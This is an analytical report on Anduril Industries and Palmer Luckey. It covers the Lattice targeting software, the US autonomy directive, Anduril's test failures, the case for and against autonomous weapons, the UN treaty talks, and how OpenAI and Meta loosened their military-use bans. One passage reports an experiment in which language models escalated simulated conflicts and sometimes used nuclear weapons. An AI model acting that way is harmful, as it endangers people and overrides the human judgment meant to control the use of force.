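# Palmer Luckey and Anduril on AI weapons and whether companies may restrict military use

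## Anduril, its Lattice software and how its weapons have performed

Palmer Luckey is an American entrepreneur and a co-founder of Anduril Industries, a US weapons company. He publicly argues that militaries should use autonomous weapons and that technology companies should not limit what an elected government may lawfully do with their products. He first became known for virtual reality, founding the headset maker Oculus in 2012. Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 for about $2 billion, and Luckey left Facebook in 2017. He has said that Facebook fired him over a donation to a group that supported Donald Trump; Facebook denied that politics was the reason. He started Anduril with several partners later that year. Brian Schimpf, another co-founder, is Anduril's chief executive, though many outlets mistakenly give Luckey that title.

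Anduril sells military drones, uncrewed fighter aircraft, surveillance systems and undersea vehicles, and the software that connects them. The Pentagon is among its largest customers. Dina (2026), in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*, reported that the company was letting staff in 16 countries sell shares at a $90 billion valuation in October 2026. The valuation is about 41 times Anduril's 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion. 商傳媒's *美軍事科技新創安杜里爾估值飆升 潛力 IPO 引市場矚目* (2026) gives a 2026 forecast of $4.3 billion in revenue and an operating loss of about $1.2 billion. Investors are therefore paying mostly for weapons that Anduril has yet to build in quantity, which is one reason its test results attract so much attention.

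### What US policy asks of an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A missile that flies itself to coordinates an officer typed in is not autonomous in this sense, because it does not select its target. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

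The definition follows, almost word for word, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a first version from 2012. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It also recognizes an operator-supervised type of autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it.

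The directive requires designers to let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but it does not require a human to approve every strike. Nobody has formally defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the setting. A commander who decides where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon may have exercised enough judgment, even if no one approves the individual shot.

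The firmer requirements concern testing and sign-off. The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or check with the operator. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A similar group of three senior officials must approve it again before troops get it. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, the weapon must go through the whole process again.

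The exemptions from senior review matter a good deal for Anduril. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend an occupied base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and select only "materiel" targets, meaning objects and not people. A counter-drone system (sensors and weapons that together detect, track and stop hostile drones) guarding an air base fits that description closely. A loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys itself by striking a target, would not fit if it chose its own targets in an offensive operation. Outsiders cannot check how the Pentagon has applied the exemptions to particular products. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the review.

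On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the directive must be reviewed every year after that. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a fast rewrite could shorten testing and weaken the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

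### How Lattice works

Lattice is Anduril's software for combining sensor data, showing operators what the sensors detect, and directing drones and weapons. Anduril's published documentation for engineers who want to connect their own equipment describes the basic mechanism.

Lattice is built on what Anduril's *The Lattice API* calls entities, which are records of anything that matters to an operator, such as a radar contact, a friendly truck or a drone that could go and look at the contact. Each record carries a unique identifier, a readable description and whatever else the sensors supply. A service called Entity Manager distributes these records to everyone on the network, so that they share what Anduril's *API Reference* calls a "common operational picture".

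A radar and a camera may both report the same drone. Software has to work out that the two reports concern one object, join them into a track (a running record of its position and movement) and classify the object, for example as a drone or a bird, and as friendly or hostile. Much of the artificial intelligence is used for these tasks. Mistakes at this stage are the hardest to catch later. If the software labels a friendly drone hostile, every later step can work as designed and still lead to an attack on the wrong aircraft.

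A task in Lattice is a command with an objective and parameters, addressed to an "agent", Anduril's word for any drone, camera or robot that can take orders from Lattice. The agent listens for tasks, carries them out and reports its status back. Each agent has a catalog of the kinds of task it can perform, and Anduril tells developers that Lattice will not send an agent a task missing from its catalog. The catalog limits the kinds of orders a machine can receive, but it does not prevent bad orders of those kinds.

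Each task includes a field for its creator. Anduril says the creator can be an operator or an "integration", meaning another program connected to Lattice. In Anduril's demonstration of the second arrangement, *sample-app-auto-reconnaissance*, a program pairs an available drone with a track and sends the drone to investigate.

So whoever configures the system decides where to require human approval, which is not built into the basic design of tasking. The demonstration covers only reconnaissance, and the catalog example in the documentation covers identifying and investigating objects, not firing at them. Anduril may well build further checks into the release of a weapon, but it is unclear from these documents what those checks are.

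### One engagement, step by step

If a small drone flies toward an air base at 30 meters per second and radar detects it three kilometers away, the defenders have 100 seconds to stop it. The table shows how a generic system like Lattice would handle the attack, with an interceptor drone as the weapon.

| Stage | What happens | Where a human may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar reports a contact and the software opens a record for it. | Nowhere. People made their choices earlier, when they placed the radar and switched it on. |
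| Identification | A camera turns toward the contact. Software merges the two reports and labels the object a drone. | An operator can order the camera to look and check the label, or a program can do both. |
| Hostile or friendly | Software compares the track with known friendly flights. | An operator can confirm the result, or commanders can set rules in advance and let the software apply them. |
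| Choice of weapon | The software finds an interceptor that is in range and able to do the job. | An operator can choose, accept a suggestion or leave the choice to the software. |
| Decision to attack | The interceptor receives its task and launches. | In semi-autonomous use, a human must have selected the target. In operator-supervised use, the attack goes ahead unless a human stops it. |
| Final approach | The interceptor steers itself into the drone. | An operator can call it off only if the radio link holds and there is time. |
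| Afterwards | The interceptor or another sensor reports the result. | An operator or a program orders a second attempt. |

With a single drone, a trained operator can make all these decisions within 100 seconds. If 40 drones arrive together, the same operator has two and a half seconds for each. Approving each decision then becomes a formality or a bottleneck, which gives commanders a strong reason to move to supervision. The directive's exemption for "saturation attacks" exists for this situation. Most of the human judgment then happens beforehand, when people write the rules for what counts as hostile and decide when to switch the system into supervised mode.

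The same hardware can be used as an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon. Anduril's Altius drones, which come in a loitering-munition version, can recognize and track targets themselves, and the company has marketed them as having a supervising operator "on the loop". Yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. By that account, the people in charge have chosen to run the drone as a semi-autonomous weapon. They could run it as an autonomous one without building a new drone, though the directive would then ordinarily require the senior review.

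Lattice is becoming more integrated into the US military's own systems. In November 2025 the Army chose it as the fire-control software for counter-drone defense, the part that links a track to a weapon. In October 2026 Anduril announced a five-year Army contract worth up to $1.8 billion to improve battlefield command and control, starting with $162.8 million, 商傳媒 reported. Software like this does not fit easily into a policy written around individual weapons. CSIS argues for treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. On that view, a major change to the software could need a review even if the connected drones and missiles stayed the same.

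### The test and combat record

Most of what the public knows about failures of Anduril's systems comes from two news investigations published in late November 2025, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) and Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. It helps to sort the incidents they report by cause, because a broken engine is little evidence of whether software can safely direct a weapon.

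The clearest software failure came in May 2025, when more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice did not follow their instructions during a Navy exercise and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Sailors afterwards warned in writing of safety violations and a potential loss of life, The Wall Street Journal reported. Going idle is better than carrying on when a boat's software cannot process its orders, but a stopped boat is a hazard to nearby vessels and a target in battle. This incident bears most directly on Lattice because one software fault disabled a whole group of vessels at once.

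In a separate incident two months later, during a Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters identified the boats' builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, both rivals of Anduril.

Two other failures were mechanical. A Ghost X, a small uncrewed helicopter for reconnaissance, crashed in January 2025 during Army training near Hohenfels in Germany. Mid Bay News reported that Anduril blamed a rotor fault, since repaired, and that Army officials said the drone had done well overall but needed better power management in extreme cold. In August 2025 a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed fighter jet, before a planned Air Force test flight in California. Fury made its first flight at the end of October.

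Some of the most striking incidents have no public explanation. In August 2025 an Anvil, a drone that intercepts other drones, crashed in a test in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres. In November two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. One fell about 8,000 feet and the other went into a spiral, according to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. A software fault, a mechanical fault or both could have caused any of these crashes. OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, treats them as malfunctions of AI systems because the drones use AI to fly. That goes further than the evidence, since a drone that uses AI can still crash because a part breaks.

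Ukraine is the harder test because the enemy there is trying to make the equipment fail. The Defense Post reported that Anduril's original Ghost drone struggled with the terrain and with Russian jamming of satellite navigation, and that the company released Ghost X in late 2023 to fix these problems. The original depended on a signal that the Russians could block, the kind of design weakness that tests on a friendly range can easily miss.

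The evidence on Altius drones in Ukraine is contradictory. The United States bought them for Ukraine in February 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, found that the drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024. Britain's Defence Ministry said that the Ukrainian navy had "expressed their satisfaction", according to DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025). Both accounts may be true, because the SBU and the navy may have used different versions of the drone on different missions. Ukraine's armed forces would not comment, citing state secrecy.

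Anduril acknowledges that its products fail. "We do fail … a lot," the company wrote in a blog post, which presented failure as a consequence of developing weapons quickly. A spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the crashes "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that the company deliberately pushes prototypes to their limits. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO incumbent defense contractors are fighting dirty*, Schimpf blamed established contractors for the bad press and compared Anduril's position to that of SpaceX in its early years. Luckey objected in particular to the story about the fire. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025), he said that the fire had covered 0.0002% of the test site. That would make the site about 11 million acres, roughly a sixth of Oregon, so he was presumably counting the whole test range and not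 just the ground around the crash.

The general defense has some merit, because engineers who test at the limits will break things, and a company with no failed tests is probably not testing hard enough. It fits a new interceptor or a jet before its first flight. It fits Altius less well, because the United States had bought that drone for a country at war more than two and a half years before the Florida crashes. It also fits the Navy boats less well, because they failed in an exercise with sailors around them rather than on a company's private range.

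A success rate would settle the matter, but Anduril has not published one. It says instead that the Altius family has flown more than 2,000 hours. If the average flight lasted two hours, that would be about 1,000 flights, and either 10 or 200 of them could have ended in crashes. The total also does not show how often the aircraft hit their targets, which is the purpose of a loitering munition. The figure of "hundreds of tests" has the same defect, because it covers several products at different stages and the company has not said how many of the tests met their goals. Luckey needs success rates to support his claim that AI makes weapons more precise.

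There are also reports of good results, mostly from the company. An Anduril representative told Janes that the Barracuda-100M, a small missile under development for the Army, had hit its targets as expected in flight tests in May 2025, using several methods of final guidance. The Pentagon has also kept buying from Anduril. On the day an Altius drone crashed, it announced a contract worth up to $50 million for testing, training and support for the drone.

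The public evidence of performance for 2026 is mostly orders. The day after Anduril announced the Army command contract, it announced a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion for submarine parts. Asked in October about Luckey's ties to the Trump administration, Schimpf said that the company wins contracts "based on the merits", Dina reported. Military buyers see test data that the public does not, so their orders are some evidence that the products work. But they also buy on price, speed and the hope of later improvement, and a contract for submarine parts doesn't show whether Lattice can tell a hostile drone from a friendly one.

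## Luckey's case for autonomous weapons and the replies of arms-control critics

Since 2024, Luckey has defended autonomous weapons in much the same words at universities, conferences and on television. He argues that militaries have long used such weapons, that smarter weapons kill fewer bystanders, that large numbers of autonomous weapons would deter China, and that Western countries that hold back are doing what their enemies want.

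Luckey has openly questioned his own reliability. At Pepperdine University in October 2024 he called himself a propagandist who would "twist the truth" to persuade people, and Gizmodo's *‘I’m a Propagandist’* takes its title from that remark. "Don't trust me," he said in an interview that the Hoover Institution (2026) recorded in May. He told anyone afraid of autonomous weapons to ask the military people who work with them, and suggested the unit that flies Anduril's Fury jet for the Air Force.

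### Traps, mines and ships' guns

In his TED talk *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, Luckey (2025) said "I love killer robots" when his interviewer asked whether anyone should build them. His reason was that for thousands of years people have built weapons that kill long after anyone made a decision. Whoever digs a pit trap is not there when someone falls in, and a sea mine damages whatever ship sets it off. His modern examples included missiles that seek out enemy radars, the US Navy's Aegis air-defense system, which can fire on targets by itself, and the guns that protect ships from incoming missiles. He said that people who want to keep Pandora's box shut are too late, because it is already open and cannot be closed again.

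Luckey's history is mostly right, but the modern weapons on his list attack a narrow class of targets that are easy to identify, such as a transmitting radar or a missile approaching a ship at high speed. The shipboard systems also have a crew nearby. Finding tanks in a town is much harder, and a drone doing it has no crew beside it.

Mines weaken his argument more directly. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them. Most of the world's countries joined, largely because soldiers and children alike can set off such mines, which can stay live for years after a war. Sea mines have had legal limits since 1907, when a Hague convention forbade unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control. In both cases states restricted a weapon that kills without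 a human decision at that moment. So the long use of such weapons does not show that they are acceptable, and states have at least partly reversed the practice before.

The treaty does not fully answer Luckey's argument. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines, the kind that a bus would set off. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left, citing the threat from Russia. Luckey could also argue that mines are a problem because they cannot tell targets apart, and that better sensors would fix this.

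### Smart weapons, dumb weapons and weapons that ask first

Luckey makes this argument most often. At Pepperdine he asked where the moral high ground was in a land mine that can't tell a school bus full of children from a Russian tank. He used the line again at TED and on *60 Minutes*, where he said the choice was "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", according to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*. Thubron reported in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* that Luckey said on Fox News in December 2025 that killing was "too morally fraught an area" to use anything but the best technology available.

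Part of Luckey's argument is hard to dispute. If an army is going to mine a road anyway, a mine that lets a bus pass is better than one that does not. He argued similarly at Pepperdine that an army whose precise weapons cannot get through Russian or Chinese jamming may use larger bombs instead and kill more bystanders. A rule that banned only the more selective of two weapons could therefore lead to more civilian deaths.

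But a weapon could use the same sensors and software to tell the tank from the bus and still require a person's approval before attacking. Anduril's chief executive has described the Altius drone in roughly those terms. The school bus example supports building weapons that can recognize their targets, which is a separate design choice from letting them attack without human approval.

Luckey gave two reasons at TED for not relying on remote control. Large wars "don't lend themselves to a one-to-one ratio of people to systems", and an enemy who breaks the radio link disables every weapon that depends on it. Both are serious problems, but they do not rule out human approval in every case. One operator can approve a group of targets, or choose a target before the drone flies into a jammed area.

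The remaining case is a weapon that must find its own target while out of contact. Anduril makes such weapons. In a story about Ukraine, the public broadcaster GPB reported that Anduril's drones "can be programmed before takeoff to search on their own" for Russian tanks. Luckey and his critics do disagree about this case, and the answer depends on how well the software performs when nobody can check it.

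In the Hoover interview, Luckey said he would bet his life on software never mistaking a fishing boat for a Chinese destroyer, given the ship's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake. That's plausible for a destroyer, which is among the most distinctive objects at sea. But his examples all compare a large piece of military equipment with something plainly civilian. A pickup truck may carry a mortar crew or a family, and the two can look alike from above. Anduril has not published success rates, which would matter most in cases like this.

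Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots have warned that such weapons may behave unpredictably and make fatal errors (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Luckey addressed a related worry when the Hoover interviewer quoted Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who feared that no one could predict what would happen when AI fighter planes on both sides met. Luckey replied that engineers can build "formally verifiable" software, which can be mathematically proven to meet its specification, and that it will respond the same way every time. He suggested that Kissinger was probably thinking of language models such as ChatGPT.

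Luckey is right that language models are a poor guide to how autonomous fighter jets would behave. Thubron cites an experiment from early 2024 in which five language models often escalated simulated conflicts and sometimes used nuclear weapons. The models were early, and the experiment has little bearing on the software that steers a drone.

Consistent software can still be wrong, though. If it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, it will make the same mistake each time it gets the same picture. Engineers can prove that a program keeps a drone inside a boundary because they can define the boundary exactly. But nobody has an exact definition of what an enemy vehicle looks like through a camera, so engineers can't prove that a program will always recognize one correctly. Kissinger was also talking about two sides' machines reacting to each other. Even if each program were perfectly predictable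 to its own designers, the two together could do something neither team expected, because neither has seen the other's code.

### Deterring an invasion of Taiwan

Luckey opened his TED talk by describing a hypothetical war in which China attacks Taiwan, the United States runs out of precision munitions in eight days, and the island falls within weeks. He said that China has 232 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States, so the United States cannot win by building more of the same ships and planes. He argued that it needs weapons that factories can produce cheaply in large numbers, and that it needs AI because it does not have enough people to operate them all. In his second version of the war, drones already stationed nearby launch within seconds and intercept Chinese bombers and cruise missiles, while uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft strike from unexpected directions. He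 hopes that such a force would deter China from attacking.

Luckey's case rests on a theory of why wars happen. He said at Pepperdine that countries go to war when one or both sides misjudge who will win, and that the weaker side gives in if the outcome is obvious. He acknowledged that the theory fits badly with ideological fighters such as jihadists.

The most direct reply is *Palmer Luckey Is Our Most Terrifyingly Deranged Billionaire*, a hostile Current Affairs article that nonetheless engages with Luckey's argument. It cites the First World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that governments can enter a ruinous war, or come close, because they miscalculate or refuse to back down. It quotes Andrew Bacevich, a historian and retired Army colonel, who wrote that "‘peace through strength’ easily enough becomes ‘peace through war.’" It also objects that Luckey's scenario leaves out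 how often the United States has used its weapons for aggression. Luckey could accept much of this and still hold that a weak Taiwan is a more tempting target than a strong one.

Autonomous weapons may also be a poor deterrent by Luckey's own theory, which holds that wars start when someone misjudges who would win. If so, a good deterrent is one the enemy can measure. China can count ships and missile launchers by satellite but cannot judge a drone's software that way, and Luckey advertises Anduril's ability to change that software "at the speed of code". A Chinese planner who sees 10,000 drones cannot tell whether they would sink the invasion fleet or go idle, as the Navy's drone boats did in 2025. That doubt might make him cautious, or it might let him assume, as he would like to, that the drones would fail.

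The other worry is that if drones that attack ships and airfields respond within seconds, a false alarm could start a war before any leader has time to check it. Each side would know this about the other, which would give both a reason to strike first in a crisis. Luckey presents this speed as an advantage, and it is one when shooting down a missile already in the air, which also kills nobody.

Luckey told CBS News that having one person command 100 aircraft would put fewer American lives at risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued for years that needing fewer people to fight is dangerous, because a small group can then kill on a scale that used to require an army. Luckey has a similar fear. He told CBS News that he worries much more about "evil people with mediocre advances in technology" than about AI turning on humanity. Cheap autonomous drones would be a good example of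 such an advance.

Much of what Luckey wants for deterrence doesn't require weapons that choose their own targets. In the Hoover interview he called for a navy of about a thousand ships or more, including destroyers with crews of 50, and for automated ships that could be stored sealed in argon gas until a war came. Automating engine rooms and rust prevention would achieve much of this. A narrower part of his plan depends on autonomous attack, mainly strikes on ships and vehicles by weapons that have lost contact with their operators.

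### Who answers for a strike

At TED, Luckey proposed judging each use of a weapon separately, by asking whether it is ethical and whether people are "taking responsibility for this use of force". He does not say that machines should bear responsibility for killing, and he considers it an "abdication of responsibility" to refuse a technology that might give better results.

Anduril has had some trouble explaining what this means in practice. After the Pepperdine talk, its spokesperson Shannon Prior said Luckey did not mean that robots should be programmed to kill people on their own, according to the TechCrunch extract in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley Is Debating If AI Weapons Should Be Allowed To Decide*. Trae Stephens, another co-founder, had earlier spoken of an accountable person "in the loop" for every decision that could involve killing. The spokesperson said he meant only that someone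 is accountable, not that a human should always make the decision. So Anduril's position seems to be that a human must be accountable for each strike but need not approve it.

Luckey also told CBS News that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" that lets a human step in. This is in tension with his case against remote control, because a kill switch works only if its signal arrives, and his best argument for autonomy is that the weapon keeps going when the enemy blocks the signal. In the same interview he described a submarine, the Dive XL, that could spend months on a mission without communicating. Designers can make a weapon stop when it loses contact, but then an enemy can defeat it by jamming. They can also limit how long and how far it hunts, as the Pentagon's directive requires. This reduces the danger but gives no one a way to call off a mistaken attack.

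Human Rights Watch has long argued that autonomous weapons would leave an accountability gap. Suppose a drone sent to find tanks destroys a bus. The commander ordered an attack on tanks, the operator approved no particular target, and the programmers finished their work years earlier. A war crimes conviction generally requires proof of intent or recklessness, and a court may find neither in any of these people.

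Luckey would presumably answer that the responsible commander should be named in advance, as a navy holds a captain responsible for a ship. That would help with careless use. It would help less if the commander could not have known how the weapon would behave, since punishing him would be unfair and the next commander would learn little from it. Accountability therefore depends heavily on realistic testing and on commanders seeing the results.

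### Dignity and the laws of war

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called lethal autonomous weapons "politically unacceptable, morally repugnant" and said that international law should ban them, CBS News reported. When CBS raised this with Luckey, he said he usually pokes fun at such critics by asking whether they think NATO should have squirt guns or slingshots. Guterres was asking for a ban on one kind of weapon, while the joke would work against someone who wanted NATO to disarm.

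Stop Killer Robots campaigns against what it calls digital dehumanization, in which a machine reduces a person to data and acts on the result. On this view, it is wrong for a machine to select a human being for death even if it selects the right one, so better sensors would not resolve the objection. Luckey judges weapons by their results, and he considers a robot that kills fewer innocent people the better weapon. One can also fairly ask whether someone killed at random by an artillery shell dies with more dignity. No test could settle this disagreement, but it concerns only weapons that target people, not interceptors that hit empty drones.

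The legal objection is more practical. The law of war requires distinction, which means attacking only fighters and military objects, and proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Luckey's school bus example concerns distinction. Proportionality is harder to automate because it depends on how much destroying a given tank matters at the time and how many civilians are in the house behind it. A commander can judge this beforehand for an empty stretch of sea, but in a city the answer may change while the drone is in the air.

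The International Committee of the Red Cross has built its proposal around these differences. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use. A drone that defends an air base against other drones could probably meet those conditions, and one that hunts destroyers far from civilian shipping might. Luckey complains of people who "write off an entire category of technology", but the Red Cross would ban only some autonomous weapons, and its rules could leave his best examples legal.

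Guterres, the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and Russell address autonomous weapons in general, not Luckey's arguments. Current Affairs answers him by name and also criticizes how he argues. When asked whether companies should make offensive weapons with no human decision-maker, he responded by asking what defines "offensive", "weapon" and "use". The magazine replies that two categories can have a blurry border and still have clear cases on either side. That seems right as ethics, but anyone who drafts a treaty will have to answer Luckey's questions.

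### The United Nations talks

Luckey also claimed at Pepperdine that "many of our adversaries" were waging a "shadow campaign" at the United Nations to trick Western countries into keeping AI out of their weapons. The public record suggests otherwise, though a secret campaign might leave no trace there.

On October 29, 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Russia had also voted against the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, ten months before Luckey spoke. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pressed hardest for a treaty. A wider group of 50 countries, including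 France, Germany and Italy, wanted a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Diplomats told Le Poidevin that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position.

China offers the strongest support for Luckey's suspicion. In 2018 it said it favored a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them so narrowly that hardly any real weapon would qualify. A treaty on those terms would have restricted China very little. China was not among the five countries that voted no in October, but that alone doesn't show that it planned to deceive anyone.

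Luckey has a stronger argument when he says that authoritarian governments will build these weapons whatever the United States does. A treaty restrains only the countries that obey it, and cheating would be easy to hide, because a software change can turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one. Supporters of a treaty have no complete answer to this. The US government argues instead that existing law governs these weapons and that voluntary guidelines would be enough.

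The two camps met in Geneva from November 16, at a conference of the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Guterres asked in a video message for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block any decision.

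*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text changed during the last night of the conference. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on November 21, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", without a commitment to make it legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and by 3:30 a.m. both were gone. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years.

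Governments will start drafting rules but have not decided whether the rules will be binding or which weapons they will forbid. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work should determine which weapons the law of war forbids and which it allows under regulation, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass might be half empty. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at MIT and founder of the Future of Life Institute, was more critical, saying that states had merely agreed to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

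Countries that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, without the consensus rule. Supporters of the mine ban did this in the 1990s, after talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban. They got their treaty within about a year and a half, without the United States, Russia or China.

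## Anduril's work with OpenAI and Meta

Without a binding treaty, some limits on military AI come from the companies that make it. They can set use restrictions, which limit what a customer may do with a product, either by contract or in the product itself. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, formerly Facebook, both banned military use of their AI models. Both relaxed their bans that year and later worked with Anduril.

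### OpenAI and drone defense

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI dropped that phrase from the version it published that day but still told users not to "develop or use weapons". It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The military could now be a customer, as long as it didn't use the models for weapons.

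On December 4, 2024, OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on counter-drone systems. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it OpenAI's most significant push into defense up to then. Interceptors are weapons, so the deal seemed to conflict with OpenAI's new policy as well as its old one. OpenAI said it complied because the technology would not go into systems designed to harm others, a reading that allows shooting down a drone because nobody is aboard.

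The companies named two of OpenAI's leading models at the time, GPT-4o and o1. According to Quartz, they planned to explore how such models could "rapidly synthesize time-sensitive data" and reduce the workload of human operators. OpenAI would train its models on Anduril's data about drone threats and counter-drone operations, and the companies would combine the models with Lattice. Cyber Daily reported that Schimpf said the aim was to help operators make "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations".

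Neither model was suited to steering an interceptor, which has to correct its course many times a second. A more plausible use is ranking incoming drones by the threat they pose. In a mass attack, a model could combine radar tracks, camera images and intelligence reports to show an operator which drones are heading for a fuel depot, for example. But the operator would have little time to check the model's ranking.

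The partnership also complicates Luckey's later reply to Kissinger, which distinguished verifiable weapon software from language models. GPT-4o and o1 are language models, and nobody can prove how they will respond to every input. Luckey's distinction still holds if the language model only advises and verified software controls the weapon. Even then, a bad summary could lead an operator to approve the wrong target.

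It is unclear how far the work has progressed. Anduril has since won the Army's competition for counter-drone fire control, which Ames (2025) described in *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* as a test in a realistic environment. OpenAI's models would fit into such a system, but the win does not show that the system uses them, because Lattice was merging and classifying tracks well before the partnership.

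### Whether "defensive" is a firm limit

Some OpenAI employees objected within days, in internal messages that The Washington Post obtained. They asked how the company could stop Anduril or the military from using the technology against aircraft with people aboard. One said that OpenAI seemed to be playing down what it meant to do business with a weapons maker. Another pointed out that Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, also began as an air-defense system. Executives replied that the work covered only defensive systems meant to save American lives. Other employees supported the deal.

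The question about crewed aircraft was fair. The joint announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), says the partnership will focus on countering drones, but the threats it describes include "legacy manned platforms", meaning ordinary aircraft with pilots. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as the "initial focus", so the focus could change later.

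Even under a strict limit to drones, the tracking data could be used to target people. If radar follows a drone from launch, the start of its track shows roughly where its crew is. A base that shoots down the drone can send the crew's position to an artillery battery, and in Ukraine both armies hunt each other's drone pilots. Lattice makes it easy to target the crew because the same track can guide another weapon. OpenAI's model would have done the same work whether the military destroyed the drone or struck the people who launched it.

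The restriction still has some value. Training on drone data should mostly make a model better at dealing with drones, and OpenAI could refuse to train one to pick out people. Base defense is also among the easiest uses of military AI to justify, because defenders have little time to react and the targets have no one aboard. The word "defensive" therefore describes what OpenAI agreed to build reasonably well, but readers can infer much less from it about what the military may do with the output.

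To close that gap, a contract would have to forbid passing the tracks to weapons used for attack, and OpenAI would need access to records to check compliance. Few commanders would accept this, because it would mean ignoring what they knew about the people attacking them. In any case, the limit soon applied to only part of OpenAI's military work, because in 2026 the company made its own agreement with the Pentagon covering far more than drones.

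### Meta opens Llama to the military

Meta, unlike OpenAI, lets anyone who accepts its license download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. The license terms forbade military use. On November 4, 2024, Meta made an exception for US agencies working on defense and national security and for their contractors, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It soon extended the exception to close US allies.

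Three days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an older Llama model for military use, despite the ban. Meta cannot turn off a model that someone has already downloaded. The ban therefore restrained American contractors, who could expect to be sued for breaking it, far more than it restrained the Chinese army. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than China's.

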